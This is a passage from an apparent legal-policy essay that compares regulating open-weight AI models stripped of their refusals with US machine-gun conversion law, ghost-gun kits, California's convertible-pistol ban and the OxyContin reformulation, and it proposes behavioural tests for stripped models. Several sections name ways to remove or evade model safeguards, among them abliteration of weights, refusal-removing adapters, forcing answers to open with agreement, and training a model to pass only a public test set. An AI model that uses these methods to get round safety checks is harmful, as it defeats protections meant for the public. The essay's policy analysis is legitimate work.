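The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Disputes would most obviously arise over fine-tuned versions. If a warehouse company fine-tunes an open-weight model to reorder stock and the altered model breaks into a supplier's computer system, either the original developer or the warehouse company could be liable.

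There is a decent argument for holding either company liable. The warehouse company chose the training data and the task, and it could have tested the result. The original developer cannot test thousands of versions it has never heard of. But if any fine-tuning shifts liability, a developer could escape it once someone trains the model on 100 examples, and the injured supplier might be left suing a hobbyist with no money.

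Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI at the White House in 2025, has drafted a statute under which anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially modifies its weights becomes the developer of the new version. SB 1047 would have applied that rule only to very expensive modifications. Ball's definition is the better starting point for a conversion law because it applies to the person who made the change and has no computing threshold. It would need a qualification, though, because it treats the warehouse company the same as someone who deliberately strips out a model's safeguards.

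Liability for unintended actions would do little about models stripped of their safeguards. When such a model gives a user the bomb-making instructions they asked for, it does what both the modifier and the user intended.

### Licenses that forbid removing safeguards

Some developers have tried to use private agreements to forbid users from removing safeguards. Meta's 2024 acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2 bars users from intentionally removing safety measures or helping others do so. If a user breaches Meta's terms, the company can end the license, and the user must then stop using the model and delete it. Google's terms for Gemma 3 prohibit attempts to get around safety filters.

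Many popular models carry no such term. Alibaba released the 7-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. It lets anyone alter and republish the work but requires them to mark the files they have changed. Someone who posts a stripped Qwen model should therefore disclose that it differs from the original, but otherwise complies with the license.

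Even where the term exists, it may not be enforceable. Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue this in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). A license normally works because copying a copyrighted work is unlawful without the owner's permission, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. American copyright requires human authorship. An automated calculation produces the weights, so they are probably not copyrightable, and in that case there may be nothing to license.

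The developer could instead sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta could most easily sue someone who clicked "accept" on its page before downloading Llama, but someone who later downloads a copy with the refusals removed from the modifier's page may never have agreed to anything with Meta. Federal copyright law can also override state contract claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Even if the developer proved a breach, it would have trouble showing that it lost money because a stranger's copy no longer refuses requests.

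Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had gone to court for damages or an injunction. They think it is partly good that these terms are hard to enforce, because strong terms would let companies block honest research and competition. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. A conversion law is one way to do that, and it would avoid a problem inherent in licenses, which protect any refusal the developer chose to build into the model, including refusals to answer questions about Tibet.

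License terms still have some practical value because a host can adopt them as its own rules and take down copies that breach them, without a court ruling on copyright. This depends on the host's goodwill and on the developer asking.

### Who remains uncovered

Ordinary criminal law covers people who do harm with a stripped model. Fraud is still a crime when software writes the emails, and the June draft proposed higher penalties for several kinds of fraud when the offender uses AI. The person who modified the model is much harder to prosecute. To convict someone of aiding a crime, American prosecutors generally have to show intent to help it succeed, and a modifier who posts weights for anyone to download usually has no particular crime in mind.

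Civil claims face a similar difficulty. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court held that social media companies had not aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul merely by providing services that the group used along with many other people. Someone sued over an attack for modifying or hosting a model would rely on that decision, but would be in a weaker position if they had advertised the model for bomb-making.

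The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to act when someone notifies them of illegal content. But a text model whose refusals have been removed is not illegal in itself, so a notice about one has little legal basis. The clearest exceptions are laws against AI tools for generating child sexual abuse images.

Present law therefore does not cover the middle of the chain, which includes the person who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, the site that stores the copies, and the user who keeps one without committing another crime. Legislators cannot close this gap simply by lowering the existing thresholds. Bringing the 8-billion-weight Llama within a frontier statute would mean cutting the threshold from 10²⁶ operations to below 7 × 10²³, which would impose paperwork meant for frontier developers on many ordinary ones. No computing threshold on the modification itself can work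 either, because abliteration uses less computing than most harmless fine-tuning.

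## Defining the forbidden item: machine-gun conversion devices

The amount of computing used does not identify a stripped model, so a drafter has to define the forbidden item some other way. Congress faced a similar problem with machine guns. It defined them in 1934 and extended the definition to single conversion parts in 1986, but judges still disagree about a few words in it. Most of the disputes concern devices that let a shooter fire almost as fast as a machine gun by a different mechanism.

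### The definition, phrase by phrase

The definition is in section 5845(b) of the tax code, part of the National Firearms Act of 1934. One sentence describes a weapon, and the next adds certain parts. The main phrases in the U.S. Code work as follows:

| Words in the statute | What they cover |
|---|---|
| "shoots, is designed to shoot, or can be readily restored to shoot" | A working machine gun, or a disabled one that someone could easily get working again |
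| "automatically more than one shot" | A gun that keeps firing by itself |
| "without manual reloading" | Leaves out guns that the shooter reloads by hand between shots |
| "by a single function of the trigger" | One operation of the trigger, whatever form the trigger takes |
| "frame or receiver" | The main body of a machine gun, even with nothing attached |
| a part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for conversion | A one-piece converter, such as a Glock switch |
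| a "combination of parts designed and intended" for conversion | A kit whose pieces might each have other uses |
| "any combination of parts from which a machinegun can be assembled" | A full set of loose parts, if one person possesses or controls them |

"Restored" is narrower than "converted." An ordinary Glock was never a machine gun, so nobody can restore it to one, however quickly a switch would convert it. Congress used the wider phrase "readily converted" a few paragraphs later, for weapons with a bore of more than half an inch. If it had used that phrase for machine guns, a great many ordinary pistols and rifles might have become contraband. In *Staples*, both sides assumed that virtually any semi-automatic could be converted, and the Supreme Court remarked that narrowing the group to those "readily" convertible gave no real guidance about what an owner had to know. California adopted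 a convertibility standard for pistols in AB 1127.

The phrase "solely and exclusively" dates from 1986. Until then the conversion clause mentioned only a combination of parts, so a one-piece converter did not clearly fit. Congress added single parts but set a stricter test for them than for combinations, probably because a single part more often has an innocent use. An M-16 hammer, for example, belongs in a military rifle but also fits an AR-15. By itself it is hard to describe as made only for conversion, but together with an M-16 selector switch and trigger it starts to look like a conversion kit.

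The words "designed and intended" also let the law reach everyday objects. According to Gun Owners of America's *The Ban on Machinegun Conversion Devices Is Archaic & Ineffective*, a person can make an auto sear, a part that keeps a rifle firing while the trigger is held, by bending a coat hanger. The hanger is lawful, but it legally becomes a machine gun once someone bends it for that purpose. Selling a device under a false label does not change its legal status. In a 2025 letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, ATF, the federal agency that enforces the gun laws, described Chinese sellers who list switches as "dog tags" or "toy car kits."

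It is less clear when an unfinished object becomes a part. Gun Owners of America objects to the conviction of Matthew Hoover, who received five years for transferring "auto keycards," flat pieces of metal about the size of a credit card, marked with the outline of an auto sear. The group regards the cards as protected speech. That dispute is more contentious for computer files used to print gun parts.

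A separate statute, section 922(o) of the criminal code, bans the transfer or possession of machine guns. According to the eCFR, the ban exempts transfer or possession under government authority and guns lawfully possessed before May 19, 1986. The maximum sentence is 10 years. Nearly every switch was made after 1986, so in practice the ban covers almost all of them.

The machine-gun ban in section 922(o) does not depend on the older registration rules, and that separation may have protected it. In October 2026 the Justice Department said it would stop enforcing some provisions of the National Firearms Act after a federal judge held large parts of it unconstitutional, according to CBS News' *DOJ says it won't enforce provisions of 1934 firearms law* (2026). *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026), published on a site run by the gun-control group Everytown, reports that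 the change affects silencers, short-barreled rifles and shotguns, and other easily concealed weapons. Machine guns are not on that list.

### Bump stocks and seven words

In October 2017 a gunman fired hundreds of rounds into a concert crowd in Las Vegas within minutes, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. He had fitted his semi-automatic rifles with bump stocks, which help a shooter fire very quickly. ATF then classed bump stocks as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. Michael Cargill surrendered two and sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024).

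The case depended on how a trigger works. Pulling the trigger of a semi-automatic rifle releases a spring-loaded hammer, which strikes the firing pin. The gun ejects the spent cartridge, loads another and pushes the hammer back, where a catch holds it while the trigger stays pulled. The shooter has to release the trigger before the gun can fire again. An auto sear removes that step by catching the hammer and releasing it as soon as a new cartridge is in place, so the gun keeps firing while the shooter holds the trigger.

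A bump stock leaves the rifle's firing cycle unchanged. It replaces the back of the rifle with a sliding casing, and a ledge on it keeps the trigger finger still. Recoil drives the rifle backward, which lets the trigger reset. The shooter's other hand then pushes the rifle forward, and the trigger bumps into the finger again.

The majority counted each bump as a new function of the trigger, because the trigger resets between shots. It also held that the gun does not fire "automatically," because the shooter must keep just the right forward pressure on the front grip. Justice Sotomayor's dissent looked instead at the shooter, who pulls the trigger once and keeps pushing forward. She noted that the president of the National Rifle Association proposed the phrase "function of the trigger" at a 1934 hearing and took it to mean a single pull.

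Both sides accepted that a bump stock's effect is close to that of a machine gun. According to the dissent, an ordinary shooter can fire an AR-15 about 60 times a minute and a professional up to 180. With a bump stock the rate is 400 to 800, and an M-16 on automatic fires 700 to 950. The majority replied that Congress could have defined machine guns by rate of fire but did not. Justice Alito, who joined the majority, wrote that the Congress that passed the law would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but that only Congress could change the text.

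The justices split six to three over the meaning of "by a single function of the trigger," 90 years after Congress enacted the phrase. A drafter does not need to decide which side was right to see the problem, which is that the phrase describes a mechanism and someone had invented another mechanism with nearly the same result.

ATF weakened its own position by concluding more than ten times before 2018 that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted bump stocks banned, warned that the agency lacked the power to ban them and that only legislation would work. Several bills to ban them stalled, and Justice Alito suggested that Congress might already have acted if ATF had kept to its earlier view. When an agency stretches a legal definition, it can remove the pressure on Congress to update the law.

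### Forced-reset triggers

The next device to benefit was the forced-reset trigger, which mechanically pushes the trigger back against the shooter's finger after each shot. The gun fires repeatedly as long as the shooter keeps pulling. ATF had long treated these devices as machine guns, but in July 2024 a federal court in Texas applied *Cargill* and held that they were not, because the trigger resets after every shot.

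The government settled instead of continuing its appeal. Under terms the Department of Justice (2025) announced on May 16, the manufacturer Rare Breed Triggers agreed not to design forced reset triggers for pistols and to enforce its patents against infringers who could threaten public safety. The government also agreed to return triggers it had seized, according to NRA-ILA's *Trump DOJ Settles Lawsuits Involving Forced Reset Triggers* (2025). The limits on a device that used to carry a 10-year sentence therefore rest largely on one company's promises and patents. ATF warns owners in a notice that some states still ban these triggers.

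Colorado legislators tried to avoid the problem by defining the device by its effect. *Senate Bill 25-003*, as introduced, replaced the state's definition of a "machine gun conversion device" with "rapid-fire device," meaning any device, tool or part that "has the effect of increasing the rate of fire" of a semi-automatic above its standard rate. That wording would cover bump stocks, forced-reset triggers and any future device with the same effect.

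But a definition by effect needs a baseline, and the introduced text did not define "standard rate of fire." A semi-automatic's rate of fire depends on the shooter, and may be 60 or 180 rounds a minute. The dissent in *Cargill* describes people who bump fire with a rubber band or zip tie that holds the finger near the trigger. Under a rule that covers any "tool," a rubber band used this way could be a dangerous weapon. Definitions by effect can also lose political support. Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, signed a ban on auto sears in 2024 but vetoed a broader bill on devices that raise the rate of fire in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *At least half of US states now outlaw devices that convert pistols* (2025).

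### What the owner must know

An owner may not know that their gun meets the definition. *Staples* required the government to prove that the owner knew of the features that made the rifle a machine gun. The Supreme Court was partly concerned with semi-automatics that can become automatic through ordinary wear or a secret modification, and may show no outward sign of it. Such a gun is still a machine gun under section 5845(b), but an owner who doesn't know that it fires automatically is not guilty.

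The Court did not expect the knowledge requirement to hamper prosecutors much. Juries can infer knowledge from circumstantial evidence, including the gun's appearance, and anyone who fires an automatic weapon learns immediately that it is automatic. Congress could still remove the requirement by saying so.

The 1994 *Staples* decision left the mental-state requirement for other weapons less settled. Two years later, Keeney (1996), a senior Justice Department official, told federal prosecutors in *Application of Staples v. United States* that appeals courts disagreed about whether the requirement applied to every kind of weapon in the Act. A statute that covers several items would do better to state the mental element for each.

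### Three ways to write a state ban

The Department of Justice's *Commentary for Machinegun Conversion Device Model Legislation* (2025) counts at least 23 states that ban conversion devices and sorts them by the wording of their laws. Seven of them, and the District of Columbia, copy the relevant part of the federal definition of a machine gun. Five cover any part "designed or intended for use" in conversion and omit the federal phrase "solely and exclusively." The other eleven leave their definition of a machine gun unchanged and ban conversion devices separately.

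The model text copies the federal wording, though the department said it was not endorsing any one formula. The commentary misquotes the federal clause as "designed or intended" instead of "designed and intended." The difference matters because "or" would cover a part that meets only one of the two conditions.

Suppose a seller offers a small metal piece that works as both a conversion switch and a keyring. Under the federal definition, a defense lawyer can argue that the piece is not "solely and exclusively" for conversion. That argument fails under the five-state version, because one forbidden purpose is enough. But the words "or intended" could also make an ordinary spring contraband because of what its owner planned to do with it. A prosecutor would have to prove the plan, and a careless one might infer it from very little.

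A separate ban also lets legislators set its penalty. Possessing a device can bring up to three years in prison in New Mexico and up to ten in Alabama. Gun-rights groups call such state laws pointless because federal law already covers the devices. Ben Baker, an adviser to New Mexico's governor, answered that federal authorities lack the resources and do not generally prosecute juveniles (Hernández, *States move to outlaw popular 'Glock switches' that make some guns fully*).

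### What cheap printing did to the ban

For decades conversion devices were rare. The Associated Press reports that ATF took 814 into custody from 2012 to 2016 and 5,454 from 2017 to 2021. ATF officials often cite this 570% rise. Other counts use different methods. ATF publishes yearly figures for devices that police recovered and ATF then traced, and the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Releases New Training to Focus on Detecting Machine Gun Conversion* gives a five-year total from September 2024.

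| Period | What the count covers | Devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | Taken into custody by ATF | 814 |
| 2017–2021 | Taken into custody by ATF | 5,454 |
| 2019 | Recovered by police and traced by ATF | 658 |
| 2023 | Recovered by police and traced by ATF | 5,816 |
| About 34 months to October 2024 | Suspected devices submitted to ATF | 12,360 |
| Five years to September 2024 | Recovered by ATF | more than 31,000 |

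The last figure is much larger than the others, probably because it includes untraced bulk seizures from smuggling cases. Hernández gives two counts for 2023, 5,816 and 4,530, the smaller being recoveries at crime scenes. Still, every series that covers more than one period rises steeply, and the supply continues. O'Neal reported that in November 2026 the sheriff's office in Hennepin County, Minnesota, announced the seizure of nearly 1,000 switches, more than ATF took into custody nationwide from 2012 to 2016.

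Cheap manufacture explains much of the change. Hernández reports that the devices sell online for as little as $20, and Gun Owners of America says that a $100 printer can make a switch in minutes. Imports also contributed. ATF told Grassley that foreign companies mass-produce the devices, and that a joint investigation had seized more than 350 internet domains allegedly used to bring switches and silencers in from China. The law had not changed, but it had relied on conversion parts being fairly hard to make, and they no longer were.

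The figures show that a severe penalty and a fairly precise definition did not stop a large increase in conversion devices once they became cheap. They don't prove Gun Owners of America's conclusion that the ban is "completely ineffective," because they count only the devices police found, and police have been looking harder, with special training since 2024. They also can't show how many devices would be in circulation if any gun shop could sell one.

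### A stripped model may have no separate part

The main clause against Glock switches covers a single part "designed and intended" for conversion. A switch is a small object that an officer can find. Abliteration changes numbers inside the model's weights and produces a file of the same size and format as the original, so there is no separate part for the clause to cover.

A modifier who uses the lighter kind of fine-tuning can publish the changes as a separate part, a small file called an adapter that users load together with the intact model. An adapter made only to remove refusals is a good match for a switch. But a modifier could easily escape the federal wording by also training the adapter to write better Spanish, because it would then no longer be "solely and exclusively" for removing refusals. The broader "designed or intended" wording would still cover it.

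The clause on unassembled parts transfers badly to AI. Anyone who has an open-weight model and an abliteration program on the same computer has everything needed to remove the model's safeguards. That includes many safety researchers, as well as a student who downloaded both out of curiosity.

The 1986 cutoff date would not work for AI models either. It works for guns because each one is a physical object that its owner can register. A copy of a model file made tomorrow is identical to one made last year, and its date is easy to change, so a law that exempted existing stripped models would in effect exempt every later copy.

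Defining the method of conversion would risk the same problem that bump stocks caused. Suppose a statute forbade "removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning or by editing its weights." A programmer could leave the weights untouched and write an application that makes every answer begin with a phrase of agreement, which often prevents a refusal. Developers also publish pretrained versions of their models that never had safety training. Someone could train one of those to hold a conversation without training it to refuse, and the statute would not apply because there were no refusals to remove.

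The remaining option is to define a forbidden model by how it answers a set of test requests, much as Colorado's bill defined a device by its effect on a gun. The statute should specify the subjects of those requests, such as explosives or nerve agents, and not protect every refusal a developer trained into a model. Testers should judge an answer's content and ignore its tone, because some answers in the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark opened with a refusal and then supplied the material. An answer should count only if it would be useful. Otherwise, the ban would cover small models that comply with the requests but produce nonsense.

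### A worked example with 100 requests

Suppose a law forbids any model that declines fewer than a set number out of 100 harmful test requests. The numbers below are invented but close to measured ones. The first two follow Sokhansanj's averages for unmodified and modified models. The other two follow the lowest and highest rates of unsafe answers that Guo and colleagues found after ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

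| Copy | Requests declined | Limit of 70 | Limit of 30 | Limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Deliberately stripped | 20 | Forbidden | Forbidden | **Lawful** |
| Harmlessly fine-tuned, milder loss | 40 | **Forbidden** | Lawful | Lawful |
| Harmlessly fine-tuned, severe loss | 14 | **Forbidden** | **Forbidden** | **Forbidden** |

The bold entries are errors if the aim is to separate people who strip models on purpose from those who do not. A limit of 70 forbids both of the harmless companies' models, and a limit of 30 still forbids one of them. A limit of 15 forbids a company's damaged model yet permits the one that somebody stripped on purpose. No limit gets all four right, because the badly damaged copy declines less often than the stripped one.

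Whether the severe case is an error depends on what the definition is for. The damaged model would answer a bomb-maker as readily as the stripped one, just as a rifle that fires automatically because of wear is as dangerous as one that someone converted. American gun law calls both rifles machine guns and uses the owner's knowledge to decide who is guilty. The same approach suits AI. The behavioral test would identify the dangerous copy, but it can't detect bad intent, so a separate mental element would protect the company that made one by accident.

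A modifier could get around a limit of 30 by removing a model's refusals until it declined only 31 requests, all on subjects that few users care about. One answer is to test each subject separately, so that a model that declines every request about fraud but none about explosives still fails.

A short test can also misclassify a lawful model by chance. If a model would decline 35% of all such requests, it would decline fewer than 30 in a random sample of 100 about one time in eight, and the law would wrongly class it as forbidden. With 1,000 requests and a limit of 300, that would happen less than once in a thousand tests. Longer tests cost a regulator little, so a statute that carries criminal penalties should require them.

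Another design forbids any copy that declines fewer than half as many requests as its original. In the example the line falls at 40.5, so the mildly damaged copy, at 40, fails. This design has the advantage of sparing pretrained models that never declined anything, but it protects least where the original was weak. If the original declined only 30 requests, a modifier could halve that and stay within the law. The design also requires someone to identify the original, which is difficult when a modifier has merged several models.

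If a test's requests are public, a modifier can train a model to decline exactly those and answer everything else. Keeping them secret would prevent people from checking in advance whether their model is legal, which is a serious objection to a criminal law. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the subjects and a large sample of the requests and keep the rest secret. Someone whose model passed the published sample would then have a defense, unless prosecutors proved that they had trained it to pass.

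### Who could hold a copy without knowing

The warehouse company that fine-tuned a model on its own stock records is the plainest case. It closely resembles an example the Supreme Court gave in *Staples*, of a car owner whose emissions rose above the legal limit between inspections without the owner's knowledge. The Court doubted that Congress, by not mentioning knowledge in a statute, would mean to imprison such an owner.

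Other people could also have a stripped model without knowing it. Someone may download a compressed copy whose uploader dropped the word "abliterated" from the name. Someone else may install a chat application that runs a stripped model in the background, without learning which model it uses. A contractor may set one up for a small business. A host that stores millions of models cannot know how each one behaves, even if labels identify some of the stripped ones.

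The user of a converted model is also less certain to discover the conversion than the owner of a converted gun. The owner can recognize a machine gun from one burst of fire, but one harmful answer is much weaker evidence of conversion, because intact models also give harmful answers, as the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark found. A user who never asks about weapons may see no sign at all.

Justice Ginsburg's separate opinion in *Staples* distinguished three things an owner might know, and they carry over well to AI models. A person could know that they have a model, that models can be dangerous, or that their copy answers the requests the law lists. Requiring only the first would make ordinary users offenders. Requiring the second would be hardly better, since most people who read the news know it. The drafter should write the third into the law and allow juries to infer it from evidence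 such as a repository's name, the modifier's own advertising, or saved conversations.

A regulator or host that tests a model could send the results to anyone who holds a copy innocently, with a deadline to repair or delete it. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples for such a repair, so the deadline could be short for models of the size they tested. A company that received the results and kept running the model unrepaired could no longer claim, as Staples did, that it didn't know.

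## Restricting products that convert easily: pistols, gun kits and open models

Police have to find converted products one at a time. When conversion is quick, cheap and private, legislators sometimes regulate the base product as well, so that a few manufacturers must make it harder to convert or stop selling it. This burdens every buyer who would never have converted anything, so it meets the most resistance.

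U.S. federal law treats some unfinished weapons as guns, so their sellers must follow the ordinary rules for selling guns. California goes further and bars dealers from selling certain finished pistols that are easy to convert.

### A pistol in 21 minutes

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun dealers to hold a license, keep records and run background checks, and requires manufacturers to put a serial number on each gun. It covers any weapon that can fire, is designed to fire, or "may readily be converted" to fire.

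Companies later began selling kits of parts that a buyer could assemble into a gun at home. Some argued that a kit was not a firearm, so they sold kits without serial numbers or background checks. Police sent the federal government about 1,600 of the resulting "ghost guns" to trace in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021, but almost none could be traced to an owner.

In 2022 ATF issued a rule that applied the Act to kits a buyer could readily complete. The agency would judge whether a kit qualified by the time, ease, expertise and equipment involved, and by whether any other necessary parts were available. Manufacturers and hobbyists sued before the rule took effect, arguing that the Act could never cover a kit. The Supreme Court rejected that argument 7–2 in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

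Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, based his reasoning on one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. It contained every part needed for a Glock-style pistol. In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit built a gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos.

Gorsuch asked whether the kit was a "weapon" and whether a buyer could readily convert it. On the first point, he observed that people often call an unfinished product by the name of the finished one when its purpose is obvious. Someone who buys a boxed table from IKEA says they have bought a table. The statute also counts a starter gun, which fires blanks at sporting events, as a weapon before anyone has altered it.

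The Court also settled the second point by comparing the kit with a starter gun. A starter gun's barrel is blocked, so the Act covers it only because it is readily convertible. An earlier case had established that a person without special knowledge could convert one in less than an hour with a power tool from a hardware store. The kit needed no more time, skill or equipment, so it also qualified.

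The Court declined to say how much longer or harder a conversion could be before it stopped being "ready." Gorsuch compared the problem to removing grains from a heap of sand until it is no longer a heap. The plaintiffs had argued that the Act covered no kits at all, so one clear example of a covered kit was enough to defeat them. Sellers of less complete kits can still argue that their products fall outside the Act.

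The majority also refused to extend its reasoning to the machine-gun definition. The plaintiffs had warned that if an unfinished frame counted as a frame, the receiver of an ordinary AR-15 might count as an unfinished machine-gun receiver. The government told the Court that an AR-15 receiver did not count as one, and the Court said that nothing in its analysis suggested otherwise.

Much of this reasoning fails for AI models. The kit was a weapon because its only purpose was to become a pistol, but a chat model that declines to explain nerve agents is a finished product with many other purposes, and few people would call it an unfinished weapon. The starter gun is a better comparison, since it too is a finished, harmless product that someone can alter. But the Court knew that the law covered starter guns because Congress had named them. Drafters who want to regulate open-weight models because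 they can be converted should name them too, rather than rely on courts to stretch an older term.

ATF's factors can be applied to AI models. Free software will remove the safeguards from many models, the person running it needs little skill, and the only equipment is a computer that can hold the model. By that standard, nearly every open-weight chat model is readily convertible. Regulators therefore can't use the test to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, unless some developers find a way to build models that resist conversion.

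### California's rule on convertible pistols

California's AB 1127 distinguishes between products. The Assembly passed it 58 to 17, according to the California Senate Public Safety Committee, and dealers have had to follow it since July 1, 2026.

The law covers semi-automatic pistols that have a "cruciform trigger bar" and that someone can readily convert by hand or with common household tools. The bar, found in Glocks and pistols copied from them, has a cross-shaped end and links the trigger to the firing mechanism. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, the conversion must also come "solely" from fitting a pistol converter, a device that replaces the plate at the back of the slide. A pistol that needs further machining is outside the definition.

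The drafters expected manufacturers to look for an easy way around the statute, such as molding a small piece of plastic into the frame to get in the way of a switch. Because a person can remove that plastic with a knife or a file, the statute provides that a molded notch is not enough to take a pistol out of the definition. A manufacturer has to change the design so that a person can no longer convert the pistol with household tools.

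The rule has several exemptions. Dealers may sell stock they received before January 1, 2026, and may still supply the police. Private owners may keep the pistols they already have and sell them to each other through a licensed dealer. Everytown, a gun-control group that backed the bill, stresses in *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California* that a manufacturer can return to the retail market once switches no longer convert its pistols and the pistols otherwise comply with California law.

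That last condition may be hard to meet. California keeps a roster of handguns that dealers may sell, and a semi-automatic new to the roster generally needs an indicator that a round is in the chamber and a mechanism that stops the gun from firing with its magazine removed. Older listed models can lack these features, but Glock would have to add both if California treats its redesigned pistol as a new model. Gun owners are challenging the roster separately in *Renna v. Bonta* (2026).

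In October 2025, the month Governor Newsom signed the bill, Glock announced that it would discontinue much of its commercial range, and it brought out a "V" series with changed internal parts that should keep ordinary switches from fitting. The timing suggests that the California law and lawsuits like Minnesota's had some effect, though Glock described the change as simplifying its product line.

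Because the definition depends on what a converter can do, a redesigned pistol that is legal to sell this year could fall under the law next year if someone invents a switch that fits it. The state can then stop further sales, but it can't alter the pistols already sold. The definition also covers only pistols with a cruciform trigger bar, so a pistol with a different bar stays legal to sell however easily it converts.

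### The challenges in court

In October 2025 the National Rifle Association, the Firearms Policy Coalition, the Second Amendment Foundation, two individuals and a firearms business sued California's attorney general in *Jaymes v. Bonta* (2025). They argued that the law violates the Second Amendment because it bans handguns in common use for lawful purposes.

The case ended without a ruling on that argument. In March 2026 the two sides told the judge in a *Joint Motion to Stay Proceedings* (2026) that they were discussing a possible resolution. On April 10 they jointly asked the court to dismiss the case, and on April 13 it did, according to the docket on the Firearms Policy Coalition's *Jaymes v. Bonta* page, which lists no reason for the dismissal.

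The Justice Department filed its own suit on July 1, the day the ban took effect. In its complaint, it calls AB 1127 the "Glock Ban" and relies on the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which struck down a ban on handguns because they are the weapon Americans most often choose for self-defense. The department does not challenge California's separate ban on switches, which supports the opponents' simplest argument, that the state already punishes people who convert pistols and should leave everyone else alone.

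Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused to block the law on July 9. The government had sued under a statute normally used against police departments with a pattern of violating people's rights, and she found that use novel and uncertain. She also noted that people could still acquire the pistols because the law exempts old stock and private sales. But she accepted that there "may be merit" to the claim that the law unlawfully restricts access to them (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion*). As of November 28 she had not ruled on the government's renewed request or on California's motion to dismiss, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. State of California*.

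California argues that the law regulates only "which models are available for retail sale" and leaves everyone free to own and carry a handgun. It adds that buyers have many other handguns available and that states have long restricted especially dangerous uses of weapons, including by banning machine guns in the 1920s and 1930s. Cam Edwards, a gun-rights commentator, answers in *California AG Again Claims Second Amendment 'Not Implicated' by Glock Ban* (2026) that a right to keep arms means little without a right to acquire them. He also argues that old machine-gun bans are a poor precedent for a new ban on semi-automatic pistols, because they restrict different things even if they share a purpose.

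Connecticut passed a similar ban in May 2026, but its exemption for older guns weakened the state's defense in court. Judge Kari Dooley blocked enforcement on September 30, writing that Connecticut had not adequately explained why a pistol made that day needed no regulation when the same pistol made 24 hours later was dangerous enough to restrict (Hutchison, 2026, *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho*). The order is temporary (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*).

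Maryland's law has fared better so far. A court ruling left it in place, according to CBS News' *Maryland's attorney general praises court ruling keeping state's "Glock ban" in effect*. Glock and others have since filed a third federal suit against the law, which takes effect on January 1, according to The Baltimore Focal's *Third Lawsuit Challenges Maryland's Ban on 'Machine Gun Convertible' Pistols* (2026).

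The same kind of exemption helped California because it reduced the harm to buyers, but it hurt Connecticut because it made the danger look less serious. A drafter who exempts existing products should state the reason in the statute, such as the cost to small dealers of stock they can't sell.

Such an exemption would fail for AI models for the same reason as the 1986 cutoff date. People can keep copying an older model indefinitely, whereas a dealer's old stock of pistols eventually runs out.

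### OxyContin and what users did next

Even a successful redesign can fail if people switch to something else. The best-measured example comes from medicine.

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases an opioid slowly. People who misused it crushed the tablets to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, replaced the tablets in the United States with a version much harder to crush or dissolve. The new tablet still worked for patients who took it as prescribed, just as a pistol that no longer accepts a switch still fires normally.

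Misuse of OxyContin fell, but heroin deaths rose from about 3,000 in 2010 to almost 13,000 in 2015. Many things changed in those years, so economists looked for ways to isolate the effect of the new tablet.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010. They found that heroin deaths rose most where misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the new tablet drove people to heroin. They attribute up to 80% of the rise in the heroin death rate to the reformulation.

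Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and heroin deaths began climbing the next month. Heroin deaths grew faster in places where heroin had already been easier to get. Combined deaths from heroin and prescription opioids did not fall, because each death that the reformulated tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death.

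*Relationship between Nonmedical Prescription-Opioid Use and Heroin Use* (Compton, Jones and Baldwin, 2016) notes that heroin use was already rising before 2010, and puts more weight on heroin's low price and wide availability than on the reformulation. The two explanations are partly compatible, since cheap heroin made switching easy. The differences between states are hard to explain by price alone, though the 80% figure is best read as an upper estimate.

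Switching would be far easier for AI users than it was for people who misused OxyContin. If one developer made its model's safeguards hard to strip out, a user could download another company's model for free the same day. A duty that bound only American developers would leave Alibaba's models available, and a duty that covered only new models would leave all the older ones available.

Heroin was more dangerous than the tablets it replaced, so the redesign may have made some people worse off. But a user who turns from a resistant model to an older one with its safeguards removed usually ends up with a weaker tool. The duty would therefore achieve most for models clearly more capable than anything already published, and almost nothing for a model with many equals.

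### What a duty on developers would require

An AI version of AB 1127 would forbid publishing the weights of a model that someone could easily turn into a dangerous one. To apply it, a regulator would need an equivalent of "common household tools," a fixed amount of effort that a compliant model must withstand. That might be what a competent engineer could do with published software in a set number of hours on one rented data-center chip.

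The regulator would then have to decide what counts as withstanding it. As in the test for stripped models, this depends on whether the altered model gives usable help on the listed subjects. Here, though, the help should count only if people can't already get it from freely available models.

OpenAI did something close to this before it published its gpt-oss models in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how the company trained the models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with other models. The altered versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology they were only slightly ahead of existing open-weight models. The company took these findings as a reason it could publish. A law could require such a test and have someone other than the developer check it.

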